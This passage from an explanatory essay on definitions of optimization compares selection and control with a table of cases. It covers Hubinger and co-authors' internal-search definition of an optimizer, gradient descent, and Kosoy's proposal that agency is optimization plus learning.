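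For selection, the space of possibilities is the set of candidates the process could construct, so a random candidate is a natural baseline. A baseline is much harder to choose for control, because only one possibility happens and the others are hypothetical.

The cases divide as follows:

| Case | Selection or control? |
|---|---|
| Outcome pump | Selection among whole histories |
| Square-root program | Selection, if each estimate counts as a candidate |
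| Ball, bottle cap, cooling rock | Neither, except by analogy |
| Thermostat | Control |
| Homeostat | Control of the magnets, selection among settings |
| Natural selection | Selection among living individuals |
| Walras's auctioneer | Selection, because no one trades at a rejected price |
| Market with trading at every price | Control of prices, with selection among firms |

Demski judges an algorithm differently depending on its intended job. For example, the auctioneer does no harm by calling out a bad price if nobody trades at it, but in a market where people trade at every price, the same mistake may leave someone with goods she regrets buying.

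*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* draws a related distinction between behavior guided by predictions and behavior shaped by selection. A hacker who breaks into a computer predicts what will work, whereas bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic without predicting anything, because the resistant variants survive. The essay notes that products of selection often do badly in new conditions and need not intend the results they reach. It adds that even a simple-looking product, such as a bottle cap, may come from a long search in which people tried and rejected many designs.

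It is unclear whether gradient descent, the method that the square-root program uses, counts as selection. One commenter on the essay says it does not, because it has no pool of candidates and rejects none. Another replies that it effectively chooses the step that looks best from all the small steps available. Both descriptions predict the same estimates, so the commenters disagree only about what should count as a candidate.

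### Looking inside

The definitions so far classify a process mainly by its results or its responses. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, classifies a system by its internal workings. In the definition that Altair's *Draft* quotes, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents.

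This excludes most of the cases. The ball and the cap represent nothing. The thermostat has a setting, but it follows one rule instead of searching. Natural selection searches through real organisms but has no written objective, while Dawkins's program has both a search and a target phrase. The pump represents its target, but it searches through real histories instead of internal options. Wentworth's one-step solver represents its function but finds the lowest point without searching.

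Even a short program can be hard to classify. Flint's square-root code calculates the objective function at every step but never uses the result, because the next estimate depends only on the slope. Deleting the line that calculates the function would leave every estimate the same. But if that line is what makes the function explicit, the program without it would no longer count as an optimizer under a definition that requires an explicit objective function.

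Filan, who wants to recognize optimization from source code, also thinks the mechanism is what matters. Someone who understands the mechanism can predict what a system will do in untested conditions. A commenter on Flint's essay likewise proposed defining an optimizer by the computation it performs, such as using abstract concepts to plan toward a goal. The commenter admitted that this definition rules out evolution and would probably need broadening.

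Altair considers the internal-search definition too restrictive for what he wants to study. The two definitions are useful for different purposes. Looking for an objective inside a program can help predict its behavior, but it can't explain what the program has in common with a population of moths.

### Does learning make the difference?

Kosoy proposes that agency is optimization plus learning, partly to warn against broad definitions. She argues that if we worried about "optimization risks" in general, we would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperatures. She adds the collapse of the vacuum in a particle accelerator, a hypothetical disaster in which a bubble of more stable space expands and destroys everything it reaches. These dangers need very different solutions from those AI needs, so grouping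 them all together does little to help us find solutions.

Some of these cases differ from agents because they don't learn. Runaway warming follows from physical feedback. For example, melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight and melt more ice. Nothing in this process learns which of several possible worlds it is in and changes its approach accordingly.

Pandemics are less clear, because a population of bacteria can become resistant to a drug that none of its ancestors encountered, even though a single bacterium may learn very little. The population therefore adapts to many possible environments without advance information about which one it will face, which is close to Kosoy's description of an agent. A market similarly finds a new clearing price when tastes change, without advance information about the new tastes. If this counts as learning, Kosoy's criterion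 includes processes in which nothing represents the end state and chooses actions to reach it. The criterion excludes these processes if learning requires a model of the world, but then the model is much of what separates agents from other optimizers.

Altair's suggestion about utilities gives another way to separate agents from natural selection. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he imagines five states, ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. Another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which action is better, because that depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B. An agent that predicts these chances needs utilities, which are numbers for how good each state is, to compare the actions. Natural selection doesn't need them, because nobody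 chooses mutations, and some of the organisms that carry them die.
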